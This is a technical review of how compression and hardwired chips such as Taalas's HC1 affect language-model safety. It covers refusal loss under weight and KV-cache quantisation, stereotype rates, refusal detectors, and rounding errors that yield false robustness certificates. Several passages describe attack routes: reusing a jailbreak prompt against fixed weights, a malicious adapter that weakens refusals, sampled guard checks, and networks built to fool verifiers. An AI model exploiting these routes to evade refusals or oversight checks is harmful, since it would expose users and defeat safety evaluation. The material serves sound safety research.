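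1. They asked the service to continue the openings of public documents.
2. They fed its continuations to the original 16-bit Llama model and counted how often the service had chosen a different token.
3. They did the same comparison with 35 quantised versions of Llama whose bits per byte they had already measured.
4. They used these versions to convert the service's rate of different tokens into bits per byte.

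HC1 had an estimated 14.6% more bits per byte than the 16-bit model, with a 95% confidence interval of 12.5% to 16.9%. On texts of about 4,000 tokens, that means 0.62 bits per byte instead of 0.54. If a token averages four bytes, the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 22% to 18%.

Manohararajah and Thangarasa conclude that HC1 performs about as well as a model with 1.7 billion weights. By that estimate, Taalas could have got similar quality from the same storage by building in a smaller, less heavily quantised model. HC1's 8 billion weights take up at least 3 gigabytes at 3 bits each, while the published 8-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B, a newer model, takes up 2.7 gigabytes.

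Exstill has an interest in the result. The method attributes every difference to quantisation, so hidden settings in Taalas's service, such as a repetition penalty, could make the loss look larger than it is. Bits per byte doesn't show which tasks are most affected.

No one appears to have published a safety evaluation of HC1's output. Low-bit weights can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, so safety results from the 16-bit Llama model may not hold for HC1. A first check would be easy because the chatbot is public, and HC1 could generate 500-token replies to all 450 XSTest prompts in about 13 seconds.

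### Repairing a model that can't change

Suppose a year after launch, someone discovers a phrase that reliably gets the model to explain how to make a weapon. If the model runs on GPUs, the developer can retrain it and operators can load the new weights onto the same hardware. With HC1, the operator can add an adapter, filter inputs and outputs, or replace the chip.

The usual type of adapter is called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves the weight matrix W alone and adds a correction:

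y = Wx + B(Ax)

A reduces the input x to a short list of r numbers, and B expands that list to the full size of the output. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has 16.8 million weights. When r is 16, A and B together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Adapters with the same r for all of Llama's main layers would have about 42 million weights and take up 84 megabytes at 16 bits per weight. The keys and values of about 1,300 tokens, stored at 8 bits, would take up the same amount of memory.

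An adapter can teach the model to refuse a type of request, but it probably can't undo most of the damage from 3-bit rounding. Rounding errors are spread across the whole matrix in no simple pattern, and a rank-16 correction can change the output in only 16 independent directions. The original weights also stay on the chip, so the old behaviour returns if someone removes the adapter or finds a prompt it doesn't cover.

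Filters, such as guard models, work outside the chip. A guard model reads each prompt or reply and blocks it if it seems harmful. Developers can update guards at any time, but HC1's speed makes them awkward to use. Manohararajah and Thangarasa expect their unbuilt chip to check a message in a millisecond or less, 38 to 39 times faster than a B300 GPU. A check on the B300 could therefore take almost 40 milliseconds, in which time HC1 can write over 600 tokens. An operator whose selling point is speed may be tempted to check only some replies.

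To remove the flaw from the weights themselves, Taalas would have to make a new chip. The developer would first have to retrain and test the model. Taalas says it then needs two months to turn a finished model into working cards, and the operator would have to replace every card. In those two months, one card running nonstop at 17,000 tokens per second would generate about 88 billion tokens. Larger models would require replacing more chips. At 20 billion weights per chip, the density Taalas plans for its next generation, DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion weights would fill 34 chips, each with its own wiring.

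Exstill's design avoids this problem by fixing only the model's architecture, meaning the number and shape of its layers, and keeping the weights in writable memory. A repaired model of the same shape can then run on the old chip. But the design fits fewer weights in the same area. Exstill plans to fit 1.7 billion weights on 526 square millimetres, about 3 million per square millimetre, compared with HC1's 10 million. The comparison is rough because Exstill's chip also has room for twelve long conversations.

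Permanent weights also make mistakes before manufacture more serious. Pai found one that would be easy to make with BitNet, a Microsoft model whose weights are all −1, 0 or +1. Microsoft published both the final weights and the 16-bit weights behind them. When Pai applied the standard rounding rule to the 16-bit weights, 32 million of 2,084 million differed from Microsoft's final weights. A chip made from the rounded weights would permanently hold a slightly different model from Microsoft's. Pai's tool therefore does not round such weights unless the user asks it to. Pai also found three short circuits in the tool's chip layouts that the standard design checks had missed.

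### A fixed object to test

Permanence also has advantages for safety. All working chips from the same masks hold the same weights, whereas the weights in analogue chips differ from chip to chip and drift with age. Testers can spend months on one version without an update making their results obsolete. A company that runs HC1 also can't secretly replace the built-in model with a cheaper one on the same card, although it could still send requests to other hardware.

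An attacker who breaks into the server can't overwrite HC1's weights, which rules out attacks that flip chosen bits in them. The adapters and the stored keys and values remain writable, so an attacker could still tamper with those. A malicious adapter might weaken the model's refusals.

The deployed build therefore includes the operator's adapter, instructions and token-selection settings as well as the chip. Testers need to know all three and repeat the tests when any of them changes. Manufacturing defects can also make an individual chip compute wrong results even if its masks were correct.

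Outsiders can't yet take full advantage of the fixed weights. Pai notes that Taalas hasn't published its compiler or any other design files. If the company released the exact 3-bit and 6-bit weights and a description of the arithmetic, researchers could reproduce the model on ordinary computers and examine its internal activations. For now, they can only send prompts to the service and read the replies.

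Because the model is fixed in the chip, an attacker who finds a prompt that gets past its refusals can keep using that prompt until the operator adds a filter or an adapter, or replaces the chip.

### AMD's purchase and the second chip

On 6 August 2026, AMD (2026) announced an agreement to buy Taalas. AMD plans to include Taalas's technology in its future accelerators and to build systems that combine the technology with its Instinct GPUs. AMD completed the purchase on 17 November, as 박 (2026) reports in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, up to $1.4 billion of which is conditional.

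Before the sale, Taalas planned a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 platform for spring 2026 and a second-generation platform, HC2, for the following winter. HC2 is meant to run a much larger model spread over several chips. AMD's August announcement mentions neither product and gives no release dates.

HC2 would replace the 3-bit format with standard 4-bit floating point, which Bajic says will address HC1's loss of quality. He doesn't say which standard 4-bit format HC2 will use. A standard format would also make testing easier, because if a developer trains and tests a model in the format HC2 uses, Taalas can build the tested weights into the chip without rounding them again. HC2's results could still differ slightly from a GPU's, because the two chips may round their sums differently.

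## Language models after compression: refusals, bias and test scores

Most compressed language models run on ordinary GPUs, laptops and phones rather than on special chips such as HC1. Someone rounds the weights of a finished model to eight, four or fewer bits and publishes the file for others to run. These versions usually score almost as well as the original on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but their refusals are harder to predict. A four-bit version may refuse harmful requests as often as the original, more often or far less often, depending on the model and the rounding method.

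### How software chooses the rounded weights

Engineers call this post-training quantisation, because the model has already finished its training. The simplest method moves each weight to the nearest available level. Many other methods try to preserve the output of each layer instead. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, write the error that such methods try to reduce, the reconstruction error, as

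E = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

W holds the layer's weights, X holds its inputs, and Q rounds them. The bars mean squaring every entry of the difference and adding up the squares. The inputs come from calibration data, a small sample of text that the software runs through the original model.

GPTQ, a popular method for four-bit weights, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset each error. Suppose the rounding levels are 0.1 apart, two weights are 0.24 and 0.14, and their inputs are usually equal in the calibration data. If both inputs are 1, the exact output is 0.38.

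- Rounding each weight to the nearest level gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, an error of 0.08.
- GPTQ rounds 0.24 to 0.2 and adds the missing 0.04 to the other weight. That makes 0.18, which rounds to 0.2. The output is 0.4, an error of 0.02.

AWQ, its main competitor, protects the weights that multiply large inputs from rounding error. If a weight of 0.24 typically has an input of 10, the output should be 2.4, but rounding the weight to 0.2 gives 2. If AWQ doubles the weight to 0.48 and halves the input to 5, the weight rounds to 0.5 and the output is 2.5. The error falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

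People who run models on their own computers often use GGUF files, the format of the llama.cpp program. A GGUF file can use more bits for some parts of a model than for others, and it also stores the scales, so the number in a label such as "Q4" only roughly matches the bits per weight. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) lists 5.24 bits per weight for a "Q4" version of Qwen3.6-27B and 2.79 for an "IQ2" version.

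None of these methods checks whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Wee and colleagues calibrate on 128 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. These contain few harmful requests, so the inputs a layer receives when the model is about to refuse hardly affect E. Adding harmful requests to the sample would help only partly, because an error that turns a refusal into an answer adds no more to E than an equally large error that swaps one harmless word for another.

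### Shortening the key-value cache

Software can also round the keys and values that a language model stores in each layer for every earlier token. To choose the next token, the model compares a new list of numbers, the query, with all the stored keys, and then takes an average of the values that gives more weight to tokens whose keys match well:

output = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q holds the query (not the rounding function above), K holds the keys, V holds the values, and d is their length. Softmax turns the matches into shares that add up to 1. Caching the keys and values saves the model from recalculating them for each new token.

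The cache grows with the conversation. Llama 3.1 8B caches 65,536 numbers per token, so a document of 100,000 tokens takes up about 13 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, almost as much as the model's weights. All users share the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. Storing the cache at four bits per number reduces it to a little over 3 gigabytes.

Outliers cause the same problem here as in four-bit number formats. A channel is one position in a key or value, and a few channels contain much larger numbers than the rest. If a channel that ranges over 3 units shares a four-bit scale with one that ranges over 100, the levels are about 6.7 apart, and the smaller channel loses almost all its information. With its own scale, the smaller channel would have levels 0.2 apart. Separate scales take extra memory, so a common compromise is to use one scale for each group of 64 channels.

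### Ordinary test scores survive well

The best evidence that quantisation does little harm comes from Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *“Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death”?*. They ran over 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. These are the average scores on two collections of academic tests:

| Format | Easier tests: 8B | 70B | 405B | Harder tests: 8B | 70B | 405B |
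|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 74.1 | 84.4 | 86.8 | 27.6 | 41.7 | 48.7 |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8) | 73.6 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 27.9 | 41.7 | 48.7 |
| 8-bit integers | 74.3 | 84.3 | 86.2 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 47.9 |
| 4-bit integer weights, 16-bit activations | 73.1 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 26.5 | 40.6 | 48.2 |

Kurtić and colleagues call FP8 "essentially lossless" and report that 8-bit integers typically lose 1% to 3% per task. Four-bit weights also did well, including on programming, where they kept 98.9% of the original score. The wording of the answers changed more than the scores did. On a 0-to-1 measure of words shared with the original model's answers, the four-bit 405B model scored 0.70 and the four-bit 8B model scored 0.58. The meaning stayed close in both cases.

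These results required careful settings. In an earlier study, the 405B model scored about 10 points lower on the harder tests with 8-bit integers than with FP8. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.7 points by tuning the method. They also chose better calibration text for the four-bit weights, after finding that random tokens reduced accuracy.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger, in *UNICOMP*, used default settings instead and found uneven damage. An 8-bit method called SmoothQuant preserved 97% of Llama 3.1 8B's performance on knowledge tests. But its score on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that tempt a model to rely on stereotypes, fell from 79% to 57%. Kurtić and colleagues tested neither BBQ nor refusals, so their results don't tell us whether better settings would have prevented this loss.

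### Refusals that fall while quality holds

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, asked whether a developer can skip safety tests if the compressed model still writes well. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, built from six models with about 7 billion weights or fewer. In nine of them, text quality fell by no more than two points or even improved, while refusals of harmful requests dropped by at least ten:

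| Model | Format | Change in text quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
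| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

The quality measure here, BERTScore, compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference text. The table includes seven of the 11 GPTQ and AWQ versions, but no GGUF file with a nominal four bits or more.

The size of the losses depends on how one counts refusals. When a language model judged the replies, the largest change among the GPTQ versions was 51 points, not 68. The same judge found no change above 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S file, which would put Llama 3.2 1B below the ten-point threshold. Yet Kadadekar reports that a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers without changing the classification of any of the nine. The figures for the Llama 3.2 1B file are hard to reconcile, but the largest losses are too big for a change of judge to eliminate.

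A second study of Llama 3.2 1B shows that storing weights in four bits doesn't by itself explain those losses. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, stored the model in NF4, a four-bit format whose levels suit weights with a bell-shaped distribution. On harmful requests from AdvBench, which Kadadekar also used, the share that the model failed to refuse rose by only 0.4 percentage points. Either GPTQ and AWQ are much worse for this model than NF4, or something went wrong in making the GPTQ and AWQ versions.

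*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) gives a milder example. Qwen2.5-7B lost less accuracy on medical questions than the other models tested, but when it was compressed to four-bit integers, the share of harmful medical requests it refused fell from 37.3% to 30.7%. Refusal rates varied much more between models, from 10% to 75% before compression.

### Refusals with a compressed cache

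Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, left the weights at 16 bits and shortened only the cache. They tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. Their main measure is

flip rate = refusals that turned into compliance / refusals with a 16-bit cache

With a four-bit cache, Mistral-7B had a flip rate of 15.2% on AdvBench, although its perplexity rose by only 3%. An operator monitoring only perplexity would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

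Other models failed at very different points. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 0.8% of its refusals at four bits. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at three bits and 91.8% at two. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% at four bits, but its perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at six bits, so many of its "compliant" replies may have been broken text. Mistral's were more likely to be usable answers.

The flip rate also leaves out harmful requests that a model answered before compression but refuses afterward. If there are any, the net loss of refusals is smaller than the flip rate suggests. This matters most for models that originally answered many of the harmful requests.

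Milder compression can cause the problem too. On vLLM, a widely used serving program, Xu and colleagues stored Qwen-2.5-7B's cache in two 8-bit floating-point (FP8) formats. The flip rate was 30.3% for the format with two mantissa bits and 7.1% for the one with three, compared with only 0.2% for simulated 8-bit integers. This doesn't contradict the good FP8 results of Kurtić and colleagues, who applied FP8 to the weights and activations in multiplications and not to the cache. But users can't tell from "FP8" in a model's description whether the operator has shortened the weights, the activations or the cache.

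### Precision and sampling temperature

Many safety tests run at temperature zero, but most chatbots run at a higher temperature. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures, and used a panel of six language models to judge about 322,000 replies.

Compressing the models to four-bit integers with AWQ lowered the success rate of attacks or left it unchanged in seven of the nine. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety behaviour before compression. Attacks on it succeeded 18.5% of the time at 16 bits and 36.0% at four bits.

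Temperature was a larger risk than compression. A higher temperature often barely changed the average success rate but made individual decisions much less stable. The measure of this instability reached 53% in the worst case. Like analogue noise, this instability helps an attacker who can repeat a request. The effects of compression and higher temperature mostly didn't reinforce each other.

### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

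In August 2026, Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, reported in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that compressed models still refused harmful requests and chose unbiased answers in multiple-choice tests. But they expressed stereotypes in 24% to 27% of open-ended replies across eight languages. One prompt asked whether to set a strict schedule for a workshop in Lisbon and Havana, which invites generalisations about people in those cities.

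The article gives no rate for the uncompressed model, but the underlying paper, which Ferrara revised in December, does. It tests open-ended answers in two ways. MBTP asks questions that touch on social groups, and CEB asks the model to continue an article that opens with a stereotype. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B without step-by-step reasoning, with Claude judging the stereotypes:

| Version | Bits per weight | MBTP answers that endorse a stereotype | CEB continuations that endorse it | Harmful requests refused |
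|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 29.5% | 7.8% | 99.3% |
| Q4 | 5.24 | 30.5% | 9.0% | 99.5% |
| IQ2 | 2.79 | 31.9% | 10.3% | 98.4% |
| Bonsai-27B | 1.13 | 31.3% | 29.8% | 98.8% |

On the MBTP questions, the original model does hardly better than the compressed versions. The same is true of Gemma-4-31B, where 31.0% of answers contain stereotypes at 16 bits and 33.4% at 2.2 bits. The stereotypes in a quarter or more of the answers therefore come mostly from the model and the questions rather than from compression. *StereoTales* (2026), which examines 23 models in ten languages, also notes that models with almost perfect scores on BBQ can still show bias when they write freely.

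Heavy compression did worsen results on the other test. The share of answers that challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype stayed within 5 percentage points of the original models' down to 4.0 bits per weight, but fell by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below. Qwen's most compressed GGUF versions often just repeated the opening of the article. Gemma at 2.2 bits and Bonsai-27B kept writing, but their rates of endorsing the stereotype were 17 and 20 points higher than the originals'. Bonsai's developers trained it from Qwen3.6-27B as a 1-bit model rather than simply rounding the weights, so some of its change may come from that training.

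Letting the model reason before it answers improved the MBTP rate of the Q4 version of Qwen from 30.5% to 17.2%, but that of Gemma only from 32.3% to 31.0%.

### Why the studies disagree

Model size explains part of the disagreement. The models with the largest losses in Kadadekar's study have about 1 to 3 billion weights, while Ferrara's have 27 and 31 billion. Larger models seem to tolerate more compression. Mistral-Small-24B kept its refusals with a four-bit cache, unlike Mistral-7B. But even Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals with a two-bit cache.

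The exact rounding also matters, even among versions with the same number of bits. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one type of test, four-bit rounding made Qwen2.5-3B produce harmful text more often. In another, it lowered the rate at which Llama-3.2-3B complied with harmful requests by 10.3 points, although the model also refused more harmless ones. The third model showed no significant change.

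Kaya then replaced the rounding error with random errors of the same size. These shifted behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but the average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real error reversed its effect, and halving the error roughly halved the effect. The direction of the change therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors, not on a general tendency of damaged models to refuse less or more. Converting the two affected models to GGUF at Q4_K_M did not change the behaviour of either, but another format with the same five bits per weight did change that of Qwen2.5-3B.

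Because GPTQ and AWQ use calibration data to set their rounding, two people who use the same method with different calibration text can produce different errors, and so perhaps different refusals. None of these studies isolates that effect. Compression can also fail outright. One of Kaya's GPTQ versions predicted text so badly that Kaya left it out of the analysis.

Detectors can create differences of their own. Abbas and colleagues write the measured refusal rate m as

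m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

Here π is the true refusal rate, s is the share of refusals that the detector identifies, and c is the share of other replies that it correctly labels as non-refusals. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests both before and after compression, and c is 100%. If compression changes the wording of refusals so that the detector identifies 70% of them instead of 90%, the measured rate falls from 81% to 63% although the true rate is unchanged.

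Keyword lists can easily miss refusals. The first detector that Abbas and colleagues used missed those that contained a curly apostrophe or began after a long preamble. In a sample that deliberately included such cases, it detected only a third of the refusals. Even a corrected detector overstated the effect of four-bit rounding. Across eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, detected refusals fell by 4.7 percentage points on average, while harmful compliance, adjusted to match human labels, rose by 2.6 points. Detected refusals fell by 18.5 points in SmolLM2-1.7B but did not change significantly in four of the models.

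Language models are also imperfect judges. Ferrara compared Claude and Gemini with a human annotator on 80 answers. When the sample was weighted to match the full set of answers, Claude's labels gave a rate of stereotypes within a point of the annotator's, but Gemini's gave a rate 6 points higher. On CEB, endorsements by the 2.2-bit Gemma model rose by 17 points when Claude judged the answers and by 5 when Gemini did.

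Finally, a test has to measure the behaviour that changed. Plain harmful requests, disguised ones and articles that open with a stereotype require different decisions from a model, and the same version can pass some of these tests and fail others. Changes in individual answers also need to be compared with a baseline. In one of Kaya's tests, even 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of the prompts while leaving the overall rate about the same. Abbas and colleagues found that with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, simply rearranging the questions in a batch changed at least about half as many answers as quantisation itself.

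### Proposed explanations

Ferrara explains the mixture of stable refusals and changed writing through margins. If m is the logit margin that favours the safe answer and σ is the typical error at b bits, the chance of an unsafe answer is

P = Φ(−m / σ), where σ doubles with each bit removed

Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. If σ is 1 at four bits, the chances are:

| Margin | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
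|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 6 | 1 in a billion | 0.13% | 6.7% |

Developers train models directly to refuse harmful requests, which should produce wide margins. They put less effort into training models to avoid unprompted stereotypes in long answers, so those margins should be narrower.

This fits the stable refusals of large models and the sudden failures at very low precision. It fits the MBTP results less well, because endorsement of stereotypes hardly increased there even at one or two bits, possibly because the original model already endorsed a stereotype in about 30% of its answers, so errors could push answers both ways and cancel out. The formula also assumes that errors average zero across prompts. Kaya's experiments suggest that this isn't true of errors from rounding weights, because all prompts share the same rounding error, which can push many of them in the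 same direction.

For caches, Xu and colleagues propose that refusals depend on a small number of channels. Perplexity reflects errors in all channels, so it can stay low while these few lose their information to a shared scale. To test this, the team found the layer where rounding did most damage and compared a shared scale with separate ones:

reduction = 1 − (flip rate with a scale per channel) / (flip rate with one shared scale)

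Separate scales removed all the flips in Gemma-2-9B's most sensitive layer, 77% in Mistral-7B's and 55% in Qwen-2.5-7B's. The reduction was at least 50% in all eleven models, so none was a clear example of another type Xu and colleagues describe, in which refusals depend on the large channels themselves and separate scales hardly help. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a companion paper by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, attributes the differences between models to how developers trained them to refuse, not to their architecture.

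Nobody has explained equally well why rounding a model's weights can stop it refusing. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Kadadekar checked whether quantisation had rotated this direction, but it stayed almost the same in every version, including those that had stopped refusing. Neurons associated with safety had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was also true in versions that quantisation had not harmed.

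### Repairing compressed models

Xu and colleagues used their diagnosis to choose a repair for each model. They either gave every 64 channels a separate scale or kept the cache of some layers at 16 bits:

| Model and cache | Repair | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Extra cache memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | First 2 layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | A scale per 64 channels | 91.8% | 2.7% | 3% |
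| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | A scale per 64 channels | 51.6% | 7.6% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3 bits | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | A scale per 64 channels | 15.2% | 7.3% | 3% |

Different models need different repairs. Separate scales for groups of channels left Qwen's flip rate at 88.2%, and keeping two layers at 16 bits left Gemma's at 79.2%. Mistral-7B, the model whose failure was hardest to notice, still lost 7.3% of its refusals after the best repair. These repairs require no retraining and slow the model by less than 1%.

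Wee and colleagues change the objective of weight quantisation instead. Their method compares three sets of probabilities for the next token: those of the model with safety training (p_safe), those of the model before that training (p_raw) and those of the quantised model (p_q). It minimises

L = KL(p_safe ‖ p_q) − α KL(p_raw ‖ p_q)

KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term moves the quantised model's probabilities towards those of the safety-trained model, and the second moves them away from those of the model before safety training, but only on the tokens where that training changed the probabilities most. The method therefore needs no harmful requests in its calibration data, but it needs a copy of the model from before safety training.

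The team rounded both weights and activations to four bits, a format the newest matrix units support. On SafetyBench, which tests knowledge about safety, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.3% before safety training and 62.6% after it. Quantising the safety-trained model to minimise squared error lowered its score to 57.2%, while using the new objective lowered it to 60.1%. On three other models, the new objective gave scores 0.9 to 1.7 points higher than minimising squared error did. These improvements are modest, and a model that picks the safe option in a multiple-choice test won't necessarily refuse a harmful request.

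### Recording the precision in evaluations

Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on developers' evaluations. Ferrara points out that a developer can evaluate a 16-bit model and release a heavily compressed one, and proposes that every evaluation state the precision and configuration of the version tested. Ferrara also wants evaluations to include open-ended writing in several languages. The proposal would take little effort and doesn't depend on the claim about stereotypes in a quarter of answers.

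A nominal number of bits is too vague to identify a compressed model. Ferrara's article says that such labels understate how much a model has shrunk, by a factor of 3 to 14, but its measurements suggest that they overstate it, since the "Q4" file has 5.24 bits per weight, not four. Two four-bit versions can also behave differently, and a version with 16-bit weights may still have a compressed cache. A useful record would specify the exact file, the rounding method and its calibration data, the cache format, the serving software and the temperature.

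Users can learn from such a record whether someone has tested their version, but it can't replace the test. Kadadekar offers a less demanding first check that looks for changes in how a model words the opening of its refusals. It flagged all nine dangerous versions and one borderline case, and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed versions. But Kadadekar set the check's thresholds on the same 45 versions, so it may do worse on new ones. Kaya recommends comparing each compressed version with its original on the same prompts, and adding an 8-bit version to show how many answers change by chance. For caches, the complete diagnosis by Xu and colleagues takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model.

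## Safety proofs and the arithmetic they assume

A test of refusals, like any other test, covers only the inputs somebody tried. For small networks, programs called verifiers can prove that a property holds for every input in a given region. But most verifiers model the network as computing with exact real numbers, which no chip does. The difference rarely matters for ordinary networks in 32-bit arithmetic, but it matters more when the chip uses fewer bits or when someone has designed the network to exploit it.

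### What a verifier proves

The most common property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input can't change the answer. For an image x and a distance ε, the verifier tries to prove that

the top answer for x′ equals the top answer for x, for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i

Nobody could check this by trying every x′. The handwritten digits in MNIST, the image set used in most of these studies, each have 784 pixels. If each pixel's brightness can stay the same or move one step up or down, a single digit has about 10³⁷⁴ variants.

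Interval arithmetic covers all of them at once by calculating with ranges instead of numbers. Take a layer that computes two logits from two inputs:

y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂

y₂ = x₁ + 2x₂

For the input (0.6, 0.2), the logits are 1.4 and 1.0, so the first answer wins. If ε is 0.1, x₁ can lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3:

| Quantity | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1 | 2 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.7 |
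| y₂ | 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.7 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.3 |
| y₁ − y₂ = x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

The ranges of y₁ and y₂ overlap, so the ranges alone don't prove that the answer can't change. But y₁ is 1.1 only when both inputs are at their lowest, and y₂ is 1.3 only when both are at their highest, so the two can't happen together. Subtracting the formulas before computing the range takes this into account and shows that the margin is always at least 0.2, which proves that the answer can't change.

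In a deeper network, the verifier passes the ranges from layer to layer, and they tend to become too wide. Many verifiers therefore keep formulas as well as numbers, as in the last row of the table.

A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. Interval arithmetic is incomplete because its ranges can be too wide to prove a true property. Complete verifiers split the problem into cases, such as whether each ReLU outputs zero or passes its input on. The number of cases can double with each ReLU, so these verifiers can be extremely slow.

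### When the margin is smaller than the rounding error

A proof over real numbers shows only that the margin m is above zero, but on a chip whose logits can each be off by up to e, m must be above 2e for the guarantee to hold.

Suppose a verifier proves a margin of at least 0.0000001 between two logits close to 5. Adjacent FP32 numbers near 5 are about 0.0000005 apart, so the chip may well round both logits to the same number. In BF16 the spacing there is 1/32, so even a proven margin of 0.01 could disappear.

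Some inputs always have margins this thin. As an image that a network robustly classifies as a 7 gradually changes into one that it classifies as a 1, the smallest margin in the image's neighbourhood goes from above zero to below it. In exact arithmetic this margin changes continuously, so it passes through every small positive value on the way. Jia and Rinard (2020) prove this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* and show that the problem occurs in real software.

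They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and two small image networks, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. For each network they took 32 images and adjusted them until the verifier could only just certify them. They then looked for nearby images that the running network classified differently, using five ways of computing the convolutions:

| Implementation | False certificates, MNIST (of 32) | False certificates, CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
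|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 certificates, 82 were false. Winograd convolution, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them. Jia and Rinard deliberately chose borderline images, so these results don't mean that a quarter of all certificates are wrong.

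Incomplete verifiers are less exposed to numerical error because their conservative estimates leave some margin. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the borderline versions. It still issued false certificates for a network that Jia and Rinard had designed to trigger them.

Jia and Rinard argue that no fixed allowance for rounding errors is certain to be large enough, because a network can amplify them. They therefore reject the remedy of proving robustness for an ε of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999.

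### Theoretical and practical soundness

Many verifiers do take rounding into account, but only their own. They round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the final range is certain to contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the chip's result can still fall outside that range. They distinguish two kinds of soundness for a lower bound L:

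- Theoretical soundness: L ≤ f(x), where f(x) is the exact output.
- Practical soundness: L ≤ z for every output z that the deployed system could produce, whatever order of addition and precision it uses.

A verifier's range can exclude the chip's actual output if the two add numbers in different orders. For example, if the verifier sums 256, 1 and 1 in BF16 by adding the two 1s first, no step needs rounding, and its range contains only the exact sum, 258. A chip that adds 256 and 1 first returns 256, because it rounds down to 256 after each addition.

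Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if it uses the same order of addition, precision and rounding as the chip. If the chip may add in any order, the verifier's range misses a possible output for some sums. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest possible result.

Trying every order isn't feasible, because there are more than 34 million ways to add just ten numbers in pairs, and a network layer often adds hundreds or thousands. Szász and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can find the worst order in general. More refined verifiers have the same weakness, because for a plain sum of known numbers their methods reduce to interval arithmetic or something close to it.

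The team then tested eight verifiers on MNIST networks whose answers depend on the arithmetic. One of these networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. A practically sound verifier would refuse to certify any image for such a network:

| Verifiers | Answers depend on precision | On order, easy case | On order, harder case | On order, hardest case |
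|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Failed | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

All eight verifiers failed two of the four tests. The precision failures are more worrying because 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic are both in everyday use. In the hardest order case, the verifiers missed a possible behavior that nobody had observed, and the network behaved normally in all eight combinations of software, processor and batch size that the team tried.

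### Certificates that allow for rounding

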